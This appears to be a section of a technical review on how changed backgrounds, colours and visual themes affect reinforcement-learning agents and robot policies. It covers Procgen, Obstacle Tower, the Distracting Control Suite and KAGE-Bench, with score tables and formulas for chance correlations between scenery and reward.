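The same agents did no better in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment where they had to find goal objects in a small maze. New wall and floor styles cut PPO's average score from 352.5 to 55.4, even though the layout stayed the same. The drop was smaller in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation* (2025), where an agent playing the shooting game Doom on its training map made 11% fewer kills after a slight change to the wall textures.

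Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modified Procgen to compare the effects of new backgrounds and new layouts. They trained PPO agents for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game, all drawn with a single background. In some games they also fixed other parts of the theme, such as the wall texture or the player's colour. They then tested the agents on the training levels with new backgrounds and, separately, on new levels with the training background. The table gives the average scores over five runs, with the percentage of the training score in brackets.

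| Game | Training levels and background | New backgrounds, training levels | New levels, training background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 12.31 | 1.82 (15%) | 11.14 (90%) |
| Chaser | 5.49 | 0.91 (17%) | 4.54 (83%) |
| BigFish | 13.89 | 3.40 (24%) | 7.16 (52%) |
| Dodgeball | 7.76 | 2.17 (28%) | 3.78 (49%) |
| Ninja | 9.74 | 3.56 (37%) | 8.56 (88%) |
| Jumper | 8.97 | 3.30 (37%) | 7.38 (82%) |
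| FruitBot | 30.20 | 11.78 (39%) | 28.26 (94%) |
| Heist | 8.82 | 4.79 (54%) | 4.07 (46%) |
| CoinRun | 9.61 | 5.42 (56%) | 8.64 (90%) |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.52 (67%) | 6.80 (70%) |
| Plunder | 7.15 | 6.87 (96%) | 5.99 (84%) |

New backgrounds lowered scores more than new levels did in nine of the 11 games, though in Maze the two were almost equal. On average across the games, agents kept about 43% of their training score on new backgrounds and 75% on new levels. These percentages probably understate the loss in some games, since an agent that runs and jumps blindly in CoinRun will still sometimes reach the coin.

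Agents can learn to play against the new backgrounds. Ko and Ok trained other agents directly on them, and these agents scored 9.85 in Climber, compared with 1.82 for the agents trained on one background. The improvement was smaller in CoinRun, from 5.42 to 7.2, and in Plunder the agents trained on the new backgrounds did slightly worse, scoring 6.05 against 6.87. These comparison agents had to cope with many backgrounds at once, so their scores are not a strict upper limit.

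This experiment mostly measures visual fragility, because the background was the same in every training level. Scrolling scenery might still have indicated progress in some games, but Chaser shows the whole maze at once, so its background doesn't move with the player. Chaser agents nevertheless lost 83% of their score when the background changed, and it is hard to see how a learned association between background and reward could explain that.

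### Varied backgrounds in training

Ko and Ok also trained agents on three of the games, Climber, Jumper and Ninja, with the usual variety of backgrounds, so a background could by chance appear more often on easy or hard levels. On the same training levels with unfamiliar backgrounds taken from top-down games, the agents' average scores fell from 8.5 to 6.9 in both Climber and Jumper, and from 7.5 to 6.4 in Ninja. These drops were far smaller than those of the agents trained on a single background, which suggests that much of those agents' sensitivity to new backgrounds came from having seen only one.

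On new levels with familiar backgrounds, the agents trained on varied backgrounds scored about 5.5 in Climber and 5.8 in both Jumper and Ninja, which was about 3.1, 2.7 and 1.7 points lower than on the training levels. The agents trained on one background lost only 1.2, 1.6 and 1.2 points on new levels, where the background was also familiar. Only varied backgrounds could have been paired by chance with particular training levels. New levels break those pairings, so agents that had relied on them should lose more points.

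Even so, the comparison is far from proof. The usual version of these games also varies the wall textures, and in Climber the player's colour, so new levels can show unfamiliar combinations. Agents trained on it also had less practice with each background in the same number of steps, and had not mastered their training levels as well. Either difference could make them worse at new layouts even if they did not use the background as a reward cue.

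### Themes in Obstacle Tower

Obstacle Tower's generator ties theme to progress. Under the standard rules described in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, 2020), another theme becomes available every ten floors. The first ten floors all use the Ancient theme, and from floor 10 onwards Ancient and Moorish alternate at random.

An agent can learn to link Moorish walls with height only if it climbs high enough to see them. In the public competition built on the game, the four best entries got past floor 10 with the help of human demonstrations. An agent that never leaves the first ten floors sees a single theme, so it can't use the theme to judge its progress.

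When Juliani and colleagues introduced the game, they trained agents on the Ancient and Moorish themes and tested them on the unfamiliar Industrial theme. None of the agents completed even one floor on average. However, most had completed only about one floor on new towers with familiar themes, so their scores had little room to fall. The exception was an agent trained on 100 towers using Rainbow, a method that learns from stored experience. Its average fell from 3.4 floors to 0.8. Human players also did worse with the unfamiliar theme, averaging 9.3 floors compared with 15.6 on new towers with familiar themes.

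Pleines and colleagues' test is more informative because their agents were stronger. They limited the tower to ten floors and removed the standard link between theme and height by alternating three quite different themes (Ancient, Industrial and Modern) at random throughout training. On new towers in these themes, the agents reached about floor 6 on average, and most episodes ended on floor 5. On two unseen themes, Moorish and Future, the averages were only 1.15 and 0.93. This drop is another case of visual fragility. It can't come from a learned link between theme and progress, because the themes didn't indicate height in training.

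The agents also did worse in some of the familiar themes than in others. One puzzle requires two precise jumps to fetch a key. The trained agent solved it in 33% of attempts in the Modern theme and 30% in Industrial, but never in Ancient. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the key is hard to distinguish from the brown surroundings of the Ancient theme. So a theme can predict lower reward even when the generator assigns themes at random, because the agent has more trouble distinguishing objects in it. A value function that gave lower estimates for Ancient rooms would be correct for that agent, but Pleines and colleagues did not test whether its estimates were lower there.

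### Pairing a colour with the right route

A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that pairs a Procgen theme with an outcome in training and then swaps the pairs. Recent platform games built for controlled visual tests mostly avoid such pairings. For example, the generator in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the background independently of the task state. This is suitable for testing agents on unfamiliar appearances, but the background is not designed to predict reward.

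The closest experiment uses much simpler mazes. In *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024), an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door in a dividing wall and reach the goal on the other side. The door is at the north end, centre or south end of the wall. In training, the key and door share a colour that is unique to the door's position, so colour alone shows where the door is. At test, both are always grey, a colour the agent has never seen on them.

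Hüyük and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less return an agent gets than one trained directly on the test mazes. The worst possible regret is 1. An agent that saw the whole image had almost no regret in training but a regret of 0.91 on the grey doors. A second agent saw the same mazes with the colours removed and had no regret in either case. The task therefore did not require colour, and the first agent failed because it had not learned to ignore colour.

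They then asked which part of the network was at fault. They kept the encoder, retrained only the later layers on the test mazes and measured how much of the lost return came back. If Z is the original encoder and π the original decision layers, the regret splits into

[V(best agent) − V(Z, best π for Z)] + [V(Z, best π for Z) − V(Z, π)]

where V is the return in the test mazes and "best" means retrained there. The first term is the loss due to the encoder, and the second is the loss due to the later layers. For the agent that saw everything, the two terms were 0.26 and 0.65. Most of the failure was therefore repairable without changing the encoder, which must still have carried useful information about the door's position.

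A third agent was designed so that it could not see the door and had to infer the door's position from the colour. Its training regret was only 0.07, so colour alone was nearly enough to solve the task. On the grey doors its regret was 0.84, of which 0.61 came from the encoder.

It is less clear why the agent with the full view failed. Its later layers may have used colour to choose a route, or they may have used the door's position but been disrupted by the unfamiliar features that grey produced. Swapping the training colours would distinguish these explanations, because an agent that relied on colour should head south when a north door has the colour that marked south doors in training.

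### Colour as a goal cue

One Procgen test separates two cues that always went together in training, though both belong to the goal object rather than the background. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a yellow line in the game Maze, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, so they seemed to have learned to seek a colour and disregard shape.

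Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a weakness in that experiment. The game shrinks each image from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent sees it, and in large mazes the goal may occupy only a pixel or two. Shrinking made the lines disappear about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. In many tests, the agents could not have chosen the red line because it was not in their image.

They therefore built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which determined their initial weights and training levels. Each agent then faced 1,000 new mazes containing two objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek treat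 a choice rate of 80% as a complete preference.

Most of the first 100 agents, trained to reach a yellow line, still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. They also moved efficiently. A trained agent normally reaches a goal in about four steps, while one that moves at random takes 96. A fall in score alone can't distinguish an agent that wanders because unfamiliar images confuse it from one that goes competently to an object with the same colour as its old goal, as most of these agents did.

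When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it over the yellow gem, while others still chose the gem. If the agents had simply preferred colour to shape, they should have chosen the green line as rarely as the red one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to how an agent receives colour. Its image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the maximum value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a yellow gem has the same brightness but a different shape. An agent that had learned to use the green grid should choose the green line. In the red grid, the green line has a value of zero and the gem stands out, so an agent that had learned to use red should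 choose the gem. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore depend on which grid the agent happened to use.

The background textures seem to influence which feature of the goal the agents learn to use, although in this case they are not themselves a sign of reward. The maze's standard textures are not equally bright in red, green and blue, so an object can stand out more in one grid than in another. If the yellow line was easier to see in the green grid, more agents would learn to use green, and they would then ignore a red line but follow a green one. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for red and green lines became much more alike, and on grey backgrounds the difference disappeared.

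The black-background agents also split roughly evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one, although many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred green to red also tended to prefer a yellow gem to a red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

The use of particular colour grids probably explains a large part of the agents' behaviour, but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal appears only in the red grid. They expected no confusion between colour and shape, yet the agents divided about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers had no explanation for this.

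The experiment shows that the agents relied on colour, in the sense that a feature associated with reward in training later guided their choices. It doesn't show that they preferred an irrelevant feature to a relevant one, because yellow and line-shaped were equally reliable signs of the goal and nothing in training indicated which the designer intended. A visual theme paired with level length would raise the same problem, except that the alternative cues, such as the arrangement of platforms, would usually be harder to recognise.

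Individual agents also varied widely. In another group of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Lee and colleagues averaged their CoinRun result over three training runs, and Ko and Ok averaged their scores over five. These averages can show a large drop in performance, but the runs are too few to estimate well how many agents would use a given cue.

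## What do changing backgrounds do to agents in continuous-control tasks?

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated physics tasks in which an agent applies continuous forces to a body, for example to balance a pole on a cart, catch a ball in a cup or make a two-legged figure walk. An episode normally lasts 1,000 simulation steps and earns at most 1,000 points. The agent can learn from camera images, and in the standard version the camera view, lighting and background stay the same. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Distracting Control Suite* that every change in the image therefore reflects a change in something that matters for the task.

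Researchers have since changed the images in these tasks while leaving the physics alone. Unlike in Procgen, a new background here doesn't come with a new layout, so a drop in score must come from the image. The drop may reflect reliance on the background, visual fragility, or slower learning from cluttered images. Which of these a benchmark measures depends mainly on whether its backgrounds appear in training.

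### The altered versions

Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, put driving videos behind 16 Atari games and in place of the floor in four OpenAI Gym physics tasks. The videos made little difference in the physics tasks because the agents were ignoring the image. PPO and a related method, A2C, learned equally good policies even when random noise replaced the whole image. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the physics tasks out of their proposed benchmark.

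The Atari agents did need visual input. With video backgrounds, they failed completely in some games and lost little in others. In Amidar, PPO scored nearly as well with flickering random noise as with the original black background, but far worse with driving videos, so the background's content mattered as well as its changing. Training and test videos came from the same set of 840, so these scores mostly show how hard the games were to learn.

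Researchers later added such videos to the Control Suite, where they became a common test for bisimulation methods, which train the encoder to group observations by the rewards that follow. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark (2021), by Nicklas Hansen and Xiaolong Wang, trains agents on the unaltered tasks, then tests them with random colours or video backgrounds. Researchers often use it to evaluate SODA and SVEA, two methods that train on altered images. *DMC-VB* (2024), by Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, provides recorded runs for agents that learn from stored data.

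| Benchmark | What changes | Within or between episodes | Present in training? | What the agent sees at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Game background or floor | Within | Yes | Videos from the same set |
| Stone and colleagues | Background, colours, camera | Either | In some experiments | Familiar or new videos, depending on the experiment |
| Hansen and Wang | Colours or background | Colours between, videos within | No | New colours or videos |
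| Ortiz and colleagues | Background, body colour, camera; wall and floor textures in mazes | Either | Yes | New examples of the same kinds |

### Experiments with the Distracting Control Suite

At the start of each episode, the Distracting Control Suite picks a random frame from one of up to 60 video clips as the background. The frame stays fixed for the whole episode in the static setting, while in the dynamic setting the clip plays on from that frame and reverses direction whenever it reaches an end. Separate scales from 0 to 1 control how far object colours and the camera position can differ from the original. At a colour scale of 0.1, an object's red, green and blue values can each shift by up to a tenth of their full range.

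Stone and colleagues compared two learning algorithms on six tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy together with Q-values, while QT-Opt learns only Q-values and searches for the action with the highest one. They ran each algorithm without random cropping and with two forms of it, RAD and DrQ. RAD trains on one random crop of each image, and DrQ averages Q-values over two. All agents trained for 500,000 steps.

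Without distractions, cropping raised SAC's average score from 265 to more than 800, and QT-Opt's from 372 to about the same level. Stone and colleagues then tested these agents with distractions they had never seen. The best ones lost half their score at a colour scale of 0.6 and a camera scale of 0.2. Blending a clip into the background at less than 10% strength also halved their scores, and it made little difference whether the clip moved. Backgrounds may have done more harm because even a faint photograph adds new outlines, while recolouring an object leaves its outline in place.

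Because these agents had trained with one unchanging background, the result is strong evidence of visual fragility.

Training with distractions made almost no difference to how well agents coped with colour changes, helped somewhat with camera changes, and helped most with background changes. As Stone and colleagues added background clips to the training set, scores on those clips fell, while scores on 30 unseen clips rose and then levelled off.

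They also combined all three distractions during both training and testing. The easy version uses colour and camera scales of 0.1 with four clips, and the medium version uses scales of 0.2 with eight clips. The table gives average scores over the six tasks.

| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
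| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

SAC and QT-Opt did about equally well with cropping on the plain tasks, but QT-Opt was clearly better on the easy version. On the medium version with moving distractions, every method scored barely better than agents whose camera faced away from the body they were controlling.

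Combining the changes also lowered scores more than their separate effects suggest. In the easy dynamic setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 80% of its score when only the camera moved, 97% when only the colours changed and 87% when only the background changed. If these losses were independent, it would have kept about 68% with all three changes, but it kept 42%.

These losses mostly reflect how much harder the tasks are to learn in 500,000 steps. Unfamiliar images cannot explain them, because the agents trained with the same clips and the same ranges of colours and camera positions that they were tested on. Static backgrounds were harder than moving ones for these agents. With four clips and no other distraction, QT-Opt with RAD kept only 60% of its score when the backgrounds were still frames. Stone and colleagues suggest that a moving clip helps by showing the agent more images. A still frame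 could also identify a particular past episode, which would let the network memorise how that episode went, but they did not test this.

### Agents that learn from recordings

Each DMC-VB dataset contains a million recorded steps, and Ortiz and colleagues tested agents on new backgrounds, colours and camera positions of the kinds seen in training. The backgrounds are synthetic images or videos of falling objects. Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, which copies the recorded actions, performed best overall. When trained on expert recordings, it scored 948 on the walker task with no distractors, 932 with static ones and 913 with moving ones. Scores fell much further on the other two tasks, from 861 to 493 with static distractors and 329 with moving ones for the cheetah, and from 587 to 103 and 82 for the humanoid.

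The experts that made the recordings received the body's physical state but no images, so the background could not have influenced their actions. Any match between a background and a way of moving was a coincidence. The cheetah's and humanoid's losses are therefore unlikely to come from a learned link between scenery and behaviour.

The type of recording mattered too. A cheetah that copied a mediocre player scored 460 without distractors and 417 with moving ones, compared with 329 for a cheetah that copied an expert. Ortiz and colleagues think this is because mediocre players visit a wider range of situations, so an agent that misreads one image is less likely to end up in a situation its recordings never covered.

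### Do these backgrounds predict reward?

Over all possible episodes, they do not. Ortiz and colleagues split the state into a part s₁ that the agent can influence, such as the positions of its joints, and a part s₂ that it cannot, such as the background. The two parts change separately:

T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(s₁′ | s₁, a) · T₂(s₂′ | s₂)

Here T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. Reward depends only on s₁, so the best action also depends only on s₁. The backgrounds in the Distracting Control Suite also do not show how much time has passed, because each clip starts at a random frame.

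Raileanu and Fergus argue that backgrounds can still become correlated with reward by chance. In their version of three Control Suite tasks, the program picks one background video from a list at the start of each episode.

The formula for chance correlation in Procgen, (k − 1)/(n − 1), gives a rough estimate of this effect if k is the number of videos and n the number of episodes. Stone and colleagues trained their agents for 500,000 steps, or 500 full episodes. Over that many episodes, the choice of video would account by chance for about 0.6% of the variance in return with four videos and about 12% with 60. The share is smaller with fewer videos because each video recurs in more episodes, so chance differences in return average out. Longer training would also reduce the share, to about 1.2% for 60 videos after 5,000 episodes. In Procgen, longer training on the same 200 levels doesn't reduce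 the 17% share calculated for CoinRun backgrounds and level lengths, because each layout keeps the same background every time it is replayed.

The correlation can be much stronger within a single update. In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, PPO collected 2,048 decisions per batch and repeated each action for four or eight simulation steps, so a batch held only about eight or 16 episodes. With a long list of videos, nearly every episode in a batch would have its own video, and the value function could reduce its error by recognising the videos. But the pairing of videos with returns changes from batch to batch, so these effects should partly cancel rather than build up into a lasting association.

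The background is also less useful for predicting reward here than in Ninja, where the opening frame doesn't show how far away the goal is. Control Suite episodes all have the same length, and a few successive frames usually show the body's position and speed, which determine most of the reward the agent can expect.

Stone and colleagues found that adding training videos improved performance on new ones, at least until scores levelled off. If chance links with particular videos were the main problem, adding videos should have hurt performance. The result suggests that any effect of these links is small, but does not rule one out, because more videos may have reduced fragility by more than they increased reliance on the links.

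Raileanu and Fergus held out a fifth of their videos for testing. On these videos, their methods, DAAC and IDAAC, earned higher returns than PPO, PPG and a data-augmentation method. Raileanu and Fergus expect their methods to help most when episodes vary in length and the agent sees only part of the level. Neither condition holds in these tasks, so the improvement may come from better learning in general, and it does not show that the other agents had linked videos with reward.

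### Learning actions from videos with distractors

Most videos on the web come without a record of the actions taken by the people or machines in them. Latent action learning is an attempt to infer these actions from the images. One network compares two successive frames and compresses the difference into a code, the latent action. A second network predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. If only a robot arm moves, the code has to describe the arm's movement, but if people are walking behind the arm, describing their movement also reduces the prediction error.

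In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested this on 5,000 recorded runs of each of four Control Suite tasks, with 60 background videos and mild colour and camera changes as distractors. They judged the codes by how accurately a linear model could recover the true actions from them. The standard method, LAPO, restricts codes to a limited set of values, which is supposed to leave room only for the action. Removing this restriction greatly improved the codes on clean videos but made almost no difference with distractors.

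Nikulin and colleagues then made several changes to LAPO. They compared frames up to ten steps apart, enlarged the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, predicted features of the next frame instead of its pixels, and randomly altered the images. Together, these changes made the codes eight times better by the linear measure, but policies built on them did only slightly better than copying the few runs that had action labels. Using those labels while learning the codes helped most. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, agents reached 44% of the performance of agents trained on fully labelled data.

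Nikulin and colleagues call such distractors action-correlated. That may be true of web videos, but the background clips in the Distracting Control Suite play regardless of how the body moves. The experiment therefore shows that a moving background can obscure the action even when the two are unrelated.

### Robot policies that follow the scene

None of these benchmarks deliberately pairs a background with an outcome, but recent robotics experiments come close by pairing part of the scene with a task. They use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models learn by copying demonstrations, so the cue predicts which movements to make rather than how much reward will follow. Otherwise, the experiments use the crossed design that separates reliance from fragility.

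The problem can arise unintentionally. The Open X-Embodiment dataset combines more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead, a task from a different laboratory's part of the dataset.

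Xing and colleagues model this with a dataset made of two equal parts that have no tasks or viewpoints in common. If u is the task and v the viewpoint, a normalised measure of how much each reveals about the other is

2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where I is mutual information, H is entropy (a measure of variety, here in bits) and C adds up the entropies of tasks and viewpoints within the two parts. With one task and one viewpoint in each part, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 4 and the measure falls to 0.5. But I(u, v) is still one bit, since any viewpoint still reveals which part of the dataset an image came from. More variety within each part may make the cue harder to learn, but it doesn't make it less accurate.

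In simulation, adding this kind of variety helped. As the range of viewpoints within each part grew, all three models that Xing and colleagues tested went from relying completely on viewpoint to succeeding at least some of the time on swapped pairings. But when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one model's success on swapped pairings dropped to zero.

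They repeated the test on a real arm with π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on one task filmed from one camera and a second task filmed from another, then swapped the cameras. It succeeded in 20% of trials, often performing the task it had learned from that camera. Adding demonstrations of a third task, filmed from both cameras, raised success to 75% and eliminated this mistake. Generating artificial views from the other camera raised success to 55%.

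Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, used a video generator to give robot recordings new backgrounds and lighting. Too much generated footage could make the trained policy less stable, so they chose the proportion by analysing image features before training. They report that this improved success in changed conditions by over 54%.

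*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a background cue. A simulated two-armed robot has to put a cube on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right, as instructed. In all 400 training demonstrations, the background was brown for the left mat and white for the right. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds and counted how often the robot used the arm that matched the background instead of the instruction.

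Four of the five models followed the background in every swapped trial, although they succeeded in 90% to 97% of trials with the original pairings. These four were therefore relying on the background. The fifth, SmolVLA, never followed the background but still succeeded in only 5% of the swapped trials. Its success rate alone would have made it look almost as dependent on the background as the others.

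On a real robot, stronger cues had more effect. In training, Gerigk and colleagues paired the colour of a cup with the side where the robot should place it. After they swapped the colours, SmolVLA succeeded in 77.5% of trials and a variant with an older vision-language model in 57.5%. When a blue towel in the background had also marked one of the tasks in training, SmolVLA's success fell to 47.5% and the variant followed the visual cues every time. These figures come from one training run per condition, with 40 swapped trials each.

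Gerigk and colleagues also propose a remedy, task scrubbing. During training, an extra network tries to identify the task from the image features, while the visual part of the model learns to make that harder. In the simulated cube task, π0's success with swapped backgrounds rose from 0% to 62%, and it stopped following the background. Its success with the original pairings fell from 94% to 85%. A newer model, π0.5, improved less, from 0% to 39%, and lost 40 percentage points on the original pairings. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the scrubbing for each model partly by that model's success on swapped trials. Scrubbing made the models follow the instruction more and the picture less, but it did not erase the cue, since simple classifiers could still identify the task from the image features after training.

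## Do more levels, more visual themes or larger networks remove the reliance?

Adding training levels weakens correlations that arose by chance, but it can't remove one built into the generator. Adding visual themes makes agents much less fragile, and larger or better-designed networks usually score higher on new levels. It is less clear whether either change stops agents from treating a theme as a sign of reward, because very few of the experiments paired a theme with reward.

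### The number of levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and on an unlimited supply. They drew new training sets for each of five runs and tested every agent over 10,000 episodes. They compared two networks, Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN. Nature-CNN stacks three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

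| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
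| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With IMPALA-CNN, the gap between training and new levels shrinks from 33 points at 100 levels to less than two at 4,000. With Nature-CNN it is still almost 12 points at 4,000.

Chance correlations between single backgrounds and level length can't explain much of that remaining gap. By the formula (k − 1)/(n − 1), CoinRun's 34 backgrounds would account for about 7% of the variance in length among 500 levels, but less than 1% among 4,000. Nature-CNN's gap falls much more slowly, from 27 points to 12. The network might instead recognise individual levels by their layouts, or by their combination of background, ground and sprites, which would still be unique for about 65% of 4,000 levels.

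A maze game in the same paper shows that layouts alone can cause a large gap between scores on training levels and new ones. In RandomMazes, every cell is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent, and the agent sees only the 9×9 cells around it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until the training set reached between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes. A curve of scores against the number of training levels is therefore poor evidence about backgrounds, even when it falls as the theory of chance correlations predicts.

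For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in all 16 games. In many games, the score on the training levels rose once the set passed a certain size. The opposite usually happens in supervised learning, where a larger training set is harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that agents learn skills on the easier levels of a large set that help them with the harder ones. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. The score on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. Evidently, agents could score well on small sets by memorising levels, while on large sets general skills improved even the training score.

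The Procgen paper also includes an experiment in which agents always played the levels in the same order and advanced only after completing one. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use. When the order is fixed, a level's appearance reliably indicates how far the agent has got, and so how much reward it can still expect. The agents may have relied on this cue, but they could equally have memorised routes, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

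### The diversity hypothesis

"Understanding RL Vision", which rated how interpretable the features of CoinRun agents were, proposes a broader explanation called the diversity hypothesis. It holds that features a person can understand tend to appear, at a given level of abstraction, if and only if the training levels are varied enough at that level. Without enough variety, an agent gains nothing from learning a general feature such as "coin" when a memorised pattern works. The "if" part is meant more loosely, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

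Their ratings fit the hypothesis. The share of features they rated interpretable rose between 1,000 and 30,000 training levels, averaging 35% at 3,000 and 68% at 10,000. The share of new levels the agents completed rose over much the same range, from 74% with 1,000 training levels to 97% with 10,000. This is only a correlation, and the researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven.

The phrase "at a given level of abstraction" matters most for backgrounds. The understandable features detected objects such as coins and buzzsaws, which are arranged differently in every level. Features closer to the pixels seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour patterns, and CoinRun has only a handful of those. If the hypothesis is right, thousands of new layouts drawn with the same artwork would teach an agent to recognise obstacles anywhere on the screen but would not prepare it for new colours. The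 researchers also tried to add variety at the lower level by retraining the agent with generated sprites and by adding noise to the images, but neither made the features noticeably easier to visualise. They suspect that simple shortcuts still work because CoinRun doesn't require much visual ability.

### Why a designed pairing survives

Suppose that theme accounts for a share η² of the variance in length over all the levels a generator can make. In a training set of n levels with k themes, the expected share is approximately

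η² + (1 − η²) · (k − 1)/(n − 1).

The second term is the contribution of chance and shrinks as n grows, while the first stays the same. If a generator with 34 themes has η² = 0.5, theme accounts for about 58% of the variance in length among 200 levels and 50% among 10,000. The association in the larger set comes almost entirely from the generator, so an agent that predicts length from theme will be right about as often on new levels from the same generator as on the training levels.

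The usual test draws new levels from the same generator, so they have the same pairing of theme and layout as the training levels. An agent that relied heavily on the theme could therefore have no generalization gap. A closed gap in CoinRun and Procgen is informative because those generators choose themes independently of the layout. In a game like Obstacle Tower, where themes correlate with height, a closed gap would be much less informative.

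More levels can still help when the pairing has exceptions. If 1% of levels break the pairing, a set of 200 contains two exceptions on average and has a 13% chance of containing none, while a set of 10,000 contains about 100. An agent can easily memorise two exceptions, but a hundred give it more incentive to use the layout. That incentive is still weak, because an agent that relies on the theme is wrong in only 1% of levels.

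### More visual themes

In KAGE-Bench, the platform game that Cherepanov and colleagues built, the agent sees a 128×128 image and can press left, right and jump in any combination. It receives a reward for reaching new ground and a small penalty for each jump, each time step and each step without progress. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers 490 of the roughly 500 units that an optimal run covers.

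The game has 93 adjustable settings. Cherepanov and colleagues chose 34 pairs of training and test versions, in six groups: the player's appearance, backgrounds, distracting objects, lighting effects, image filters and the colour of the terrain. Within each pair, only one visual setting changes. They trained ten PPO agents per pair for 25 million steps.

Their theorem equates such a change with a change of induced policy. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that rendering ξ shows state s as image o, and let π be a policy that acts on the current image alone. The induced policy is

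π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s).

The action depends on the state only through the image, so the sum is the probability of each action in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the rules that determine it are the same under every rendering. Playing π in the rendered game therefore produces the same sequences of states and actions, with the same probabilities, as playing π_ξ in the underlying game. Return, distance and success depend only on those sequences, so they match too.

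For example, suppose an agent at the edge of a pit jumps with probability 0.95 when the background is black and 0.20 when it is purple. Changing the background from black to purple has exactly the same effect there as replacing a player who nearly always jumps with one who usually doesn't. The equivalence as stated doesn't cover agents with memory, because their actions can also depend on earlier images.

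The table shows the results for backgrounds when the player is a plain circle. The loss is the fall in success as a percentage of success in training.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success at test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple | 90% | 7% | 92.2% |
| Black | Purple, lime and indigo | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Black | Random noise | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
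| Black | 128 images | 90% | 6% | 93.3% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 80% | 65% | 18.8% |
| One image | Another image | 94% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Three images | Another image | 77% | 78% | None |

The cleanest comparison is between the two rows that end in purple, lime and indigo, which use the same test. Agents trained on black succeeded 1% of the time, while agents trained on only three colours succeeded 65%, even though none of those colours appeared in the test.

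Training with a single background image also prepared agents far better than training with a single colour. An image contains many shades and outlines, and the game can scroll it as the character runs, so the agent sees a changing background even though the image is always the same. This suggests that the number of backgrounds is a crude measure of variety.

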